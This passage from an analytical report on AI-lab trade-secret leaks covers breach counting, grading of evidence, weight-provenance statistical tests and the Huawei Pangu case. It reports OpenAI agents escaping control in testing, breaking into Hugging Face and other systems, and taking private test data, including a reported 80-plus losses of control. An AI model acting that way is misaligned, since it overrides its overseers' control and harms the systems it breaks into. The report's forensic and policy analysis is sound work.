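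OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. It wants the law to require companies to monitor models during development for incidents such as breaking into computers or reading confidential information. One expert suspects this would also burden smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That may be true, but it isn't a good reason to reject the proposal. Arnold and Llerena would go further and extend reporting to model theft and loss of control, even when nobody has been harmed.

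### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those claims don't depend on whether SB 53 required a report.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by responding to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

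Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

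The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published account is slightly more favourable to the company, as it says that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The two versions are largely consistent if OpenAI detected the intrusion into its own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to recognise the attack on Hugging Face.

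None of these claims is about trade secrets. If the owner of a private dataset sued OpenAI for misappropriation, it would have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that its agents had obtained the data improperly. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes court guidance on liability in such situations as uncertain. OpenAI could plausibly deny knowing about the copying when it happened, but its defence would be much weaker if it used the data after 20 July.

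### How to count a supplier's breach

Supplier breaches are easy to count more than once. The LiteLLM attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which had several labs as customers. It could be counted as one attack, thousands of breaches, or a separate leak for each of those labs. The same problem arises with MOVEit, a file-transfer program that a criminal group exploited in 2023 to breach hundreds of organisations, affecting nearly 100 million people.

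Public databases have the same difficulty. The OECD's monitor has one entry about the supply-chain attack that reached Mercor and another about the lawsuits that followed. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) dates from the day before OpenAI admitted its role, so it describes the victim and an unidentified agent. A reader who later read about OpenAI losing control of its agents could easily mistake that for a separate incident.

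A workable rule is to count each continuous intrusion into one company's systems as one breach. The record should name the affected customers and link to any wider attack, but neither should count as another breach.

A supplier's breach should also count as a lab's leak if the material was the lab's secret, an unauthorised person obtained it, and it would let that person run the lab's model or save a competent rival a substantial part of the work. If the material was only exposed, the lab's entry should say "exposure". If the lab was merely a customer of the supplier, it shouldn't have an entry.

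For example, a breach at a vendor that works for five labs might expose the rubrics of two. That is one breach in which two labs had a leak. Counting the labs' announcements would give two incidents, and counting all the vendor's customers would give five.

| Case | Breaches | Frontier labs with a publicly confirmed leak of trade secrets | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | 1 | 0 | Loss of OpenAI users' personal data |
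| Mercor | 1 | 0 | Breach of workers' data, with possible exposure of several labs' methods |
| Fireworks AI | 2 | 0 | Loss of customers' credentials, datasets and incomplete models |
| Claude Mythos | 1 | 0 | Unauthorised use of a restricted model |
| Hugging Face | At least 3 | 0 | Leak of private test data, with OpenAI as the developer of the intruder |

The Hugging Face case counts as at least three breaches because the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems, and an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. The three records should link to one another so that anyone counting attacks rather than breaches can count them as one.

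These entries can change. If Meta confirmed next year that a rival had obtained its labelling instructions from the Mercor data, the number of labs with a leak would rise from zero to one, with no change in the number of breaches. The record should keep the date of the breach, or the same theft might be counted in both 2026 and 2027.

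## How an alleged leak is confirmed

A record should list a leak as confirmed, alleged or possible, depending on the evidence. Thieves have strong reasons to hide a theft, and owners often do too. Outsiders usually have to judge a claim from incomplete accounts by people with something to gain.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | Why it carries weight | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
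| Court finding | Each side can challenge the other's evidence | It covers only what the parties disputed, and may come years later |
| Owner's confirmation | The owner can compare the leaked material with its own files | The owner may understate or overstate the loss |
| Independent technical comparison | Other people can repeat it | It can show copying without showing who copied or whether they had permission |
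| Several named sources | Readers can judge what each person was in a position to know | They may all be repeating the same rumour |
| One anonymous source | An insider may talk only on this condition | Readers can't judge the person's access or motives |
| Attacker's boast | Attackers know what they took | They want a ransom, a buyer or fame |

Only a finding of fact belongs in the top row. Judge Lin's dismissal of xAI's suit against OpenAI doesn't qualify, because at that stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Her ruling doesn't establish whether engineers took xAI's files. A settlement usually doesn't produce a finding of fact either.

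Which evidence is strongest also depends on the question. A good technical comparison shows whether two models are related more reliably than the owner's word does, but it can't show whether the owner gave permission. Several named sources are no better than one if they all heard the same rumour, as may have happened with the reports of GPT-4's size. The hackers' claims about Mercor deserved more attention once they had published samples, though the samples proved only that the hackers had the data they published.

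An owner's confirmation of a leak is most convincing when it embarrasses the owner, and least convincing when it supports a demand for money or help. Denying a leak protects a company's reputation and leaves potential buyers unsure whether a stolen file is genuine, while exaggerating one may win the company higher damages or more government support. Staying silent carries little risk if no law requires a report, and it avoids revealing to the hacker how much investigators know.

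These motives can conflict. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, raised both possibilities about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down its loss of control, but a dramatic account also advertised how capable its models were. The FBI declined to comment, so at first outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for information.

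### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024, in an article that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

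Executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. According to two people familiar with the incident, the executives decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They took the hacker to be a private individual and knew of nothing that linked him or her to another state, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

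OpenAI probably had no legal duty to announce the breach. The AI incident laws and the SEC's rule came later, and data breach laws mainly protect personal information. The decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend, because a private individual can sell secrets to a government and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to identify the hacker.

Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way, and questioned how seriously the company took security. The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner to send the board his memo about foreign spies. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times in June 2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned Anthropic's latest system. Her answer gives some support to OpenAI's view of the national security risk, but the theft could still be commercially harmful.

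It isn't clear how much a rival could have learned. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that nobody believed the breach had exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. This is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, unless "algorithms" means the code itself. Engineers can explain a method in a chat without posting code, so the value of the theft depends on what they wrote.

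OpenAI hadn't confirmed the breach when ITPro wrote about it, and it didn't immediately answer questions from Reuters, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The Times report is still credible. Its two anonymous sources described a company-wide meeting, so many other people could have contradicted their account, and Aschenbrenner had already mentioned a security incident on a podcast under his own name. OpenAI's spokeswoman disputed his conclusions about security, but the Times doesn't quote her as denying the breach. The breach is best described as well supported but not confirmed by OpenAI.

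### How to test two models for a common origin

Evidence about stolen weights can be much stronger, because anyone who has two models' weights can test whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) introduces a way to do this.

A language model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. The lab sets these weights to random numbers before training, so chance determines which unit in a layer ends up doing a particular job. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, would not change the model's answers.

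The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. If that is true, the numbering of units in one model is unrelated to the numbering in the other, so randomly renumbering the first model's units shouldn't tend to make it less similar to the second. But if a developer made one model by retraining the other, unit 17, for example, will usually have a similar function in both, and renumbering will make the models less similar.

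The tester therefore measures how similar the two models are, randomly renumbers one of them many times, and measures the similarity again each time. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as extreme) / (1 + number of permutations)

A permutation is one random renumbering, and "at least as extreme" means at least as similar as the original pair. The 1 in both the numerator and the denominator counts the original numbering, which is also one of the possible numberings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact.

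Suppose the tester makes 99 permutations and four of them score at least as high as the original. Then p is 5/100, or 0.05. If none does, p is 1/100, or 0.01, the lowest p-value 99 permutations can give. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 permutations. Some software leaves out the added 1s and can report a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises this because no random sample of permutations can justify a p-value of zero.

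A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would give a result this extreme at most 1% of the time, not that there is a 99% chance that someone copied the model. The distinction matters when a tester screens many models without suspecting any particular one, because a 1% false alarm rate produces one or two false alarms in every 141 independent pairs.

The method assumes that training treats all units alike, as the usual training methods do. Only one of the two models has to have been trained this way, so an owner can rely on a low p-value without trusting the suspect's description of how it trained its model.

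### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were not. The permutation test separated the two groups, and the related pairs got the lowest p-value possible with the 99 permutations used.

A faster version of the test gave much smaller p-values. The researchers matched each unit in one model with its most similar unit in the other, then checked how well the numbering of the matched units agreed. They could calculate the p-value directly because they knew how this measure behaves for independent models. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, including one in which developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. The test also linked Miqu to Llama 2, as Mistral's chief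 executive had said.

Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was less similar to Llama 2 than some unrelated models were.

The tests also correctly treated two nearly identical models as independent when they had been trained on the same data from different random weights. This is reassuring for a lab that happens to use the same public data as a rival. But the tests also treat a distilled model as independent of the model it imitates, so they can't settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Chinese labs.

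A thief can easily defeat the basic test by renumbering the units of the stolen model. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which matches the two models' units twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the matchings agree. A thief would have to renumber both sets of weights in the same way. The test still detected a relationship after they replaced and retrained any one of 32 layers. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, although its results for the 141 independent pairs looked roughly as expected for unrelated models.

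### Later tests

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also calculates p-values, but starts with the list of numbers that represents each token. To see whether a thief could hide a model's origin by changing how it splits text into tokens, Zhang and Goldstein replaced these lists in a small Qwen model and continued training it. The test found no relationship to the original model after 1.6 billion tokens of training but a clear one after 3.3 billion, because the new lists had come to fit the old weights.

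Other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value, so someone has to decide what score is suspicious. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on their similarity to Llama 2. Llama 2's descendants scored at least 0.89 in the main comparison. One unrelated model scored 0.00 and another 0.50, so a middling score alone is weak evidence of copying.

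All of these tests need the weights of both models, and a rival that had stolen a model is unlikely to publish its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't need the suspect model's weights. Models memorize the later parts of their training data slightly better than the earlier parts, so an owner that shuffled its data can check whether the suspect model predicts the later examples better. A model with a different origin would show no such pattern, because the order was random.

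One statistical test of whether a suspect model was made from the owner's model requires the owner's training records and enough access to the suspect model to estimate the probability it assigns to each training example. Researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that developers had made from public ones, and got p-values of about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The largest models tested had 12 billion parameters, so a frontier lab would want to try the test on its own much larger models before relying on it in court.

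Simpler comparisons of outputs can point to the wrong model. In the tests in *TokenPrint* (2026), when the method failed to rank a model's true parent first, it ranked a relative from the same developer first. This error matters a lot if the developer published one of those models and kept the other secret.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba.

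*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused Huawei of making Pangu by copying the weights of Alibaba's Qwen into a larger model and continuing to train it, a technique called upcycling. The paper measured how widely the weights were spread in four parts of each layer, which gave four curves for each model. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Another model, which Alibaba had openly made by upcycling, also kept its parent's curves.

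The accusers also found a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. A former employee separately claimed that Pangu reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei's AI lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had made important innovations in the design, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

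A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but it can't be treated as a p-value for common origin, because nobody has shown how high unrelated models can score by chance. If most pairs score between 0.3 and 0.7, the curves of unrelated models evidently tend to look alike. Pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which could come from shared training methods as well as shared weights.

The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but Huawei could have done that without copying the weights. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen. The accusers guessed that Huawei had replaced the mismatched parts. Zhang and Goldstein's experiment shows that this is feasible, but not that Huawei did it. The score was a good reason to investigate further, and other researchers could because Huawei had published the weights. Zhang and Goldstein describe Pangu as a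 model "of unclear origin".

### Why a common origin doesn't prove theft

Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei didn't steal a trade secret, because Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that lets people modify and reuse it. Huawei would have falsely claimed that it trained the model independently, and perhaps broken the licence's rules on attribution. Wang and colleagues cite a similar false claim from an earlier case, involving a model called Llama3-V.

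Two models could also be innocently related if both descend from the same public model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish this from one model being the parent of the other. The case is much stronger if the suspect model matches one that the lab never released publicly. The lab would still have to rule out a licence or an authorised copy, and a trade secret claim against the company using the model would also depend on what that company knew.

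These limits make public accusations risky. *AttnDiff* (2026), which describes another test of this kind, warns that mistaken results could lead to legal accusations against honest developers. It recommends that people review the results before anyone acts on them. Zhang and Goldstein likewise say they didn't design their method for making direct accusations.

### Why stolen methods are harder to test for

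Nobody has a comparable test for a stolen training method. The tests for stolen weights work because every model starts from random numbers, which leave a pattern that an independently trained model is extremely unlikely to share. A training method has no such random pattern, and two labs can independently arrive at the same one because it works. For example, both could discover that a model learns best from problems it solves half the time.

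A tester would need to know how likely a rival was to find the method without help. That depends on the rival's staff, its experiments and what others in the field already knew. Nobody can rerun the rival's research repeatedly to see how often it finds the method.

Without direct evidence of copying, the best test is to look for matching details that don't affect performance. Suppose a lab's recipe contains three settings that each have ten equally good values. A rival that chose its own values at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three, so a match would be good evidence that it had copied the written recipe. The lack of a match wouldn't rule out a leak, because a careful thief would change those settings and someone working from memory might never have known them.

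The same problem affects stolen data. If a rival stole a lab's dataset and reshuffled it before training, the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues would not detect the theft, because it relies on the order of the data, not its content.

### Which date to use

A leak has at least three dates: when it happened, when the owner discovered it, and when the public heard about it. For the intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system, these are early 2023, no later than April 2023, and July 2024. A list that used only the last date would make OpenAI's security look better in 2023 and worse in 2024 than it was.

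A record should include the dates when the leak happened, when it was discovered, and when it was disclosed. Counts of leaks per year should use the first date, which can be a range if nobody knows exactly when the thief got in. The time between the leak and its discovery measures how well the lab monitors its systems, and the time between discovery and disclosure reflects how open the lab is.

The time a lab takes to discover its role in an attack is easily confused with the time it then takes to disclose it. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) covered a report that measured OpenAI's delay from the weekend of the attack, 11 July. But OpenAI says it recognised its connection to the attack only on 20 July, so the ten days mostly measure how long it took to understand what its agents had done. That delay is a serious criticism of OpenAI, but a different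 one from hiding a known attack.

Reporting deadlines have to start from discovery, because a lab can't report a leak it doesn't know about. But this lets a lab postpone the deadline by not looking very hard. New York's rule partly solves this problem, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company has three years to sue after discovering a theft, so OpenAI's time to sue the hacker over the 2023 intrusion ran out by April 2026. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the crime, regardless of when it was discovered, which gives them until early 2028. A lab that keeps a theft secret for several years may therefore leave prosecutors too little time to bring a case.
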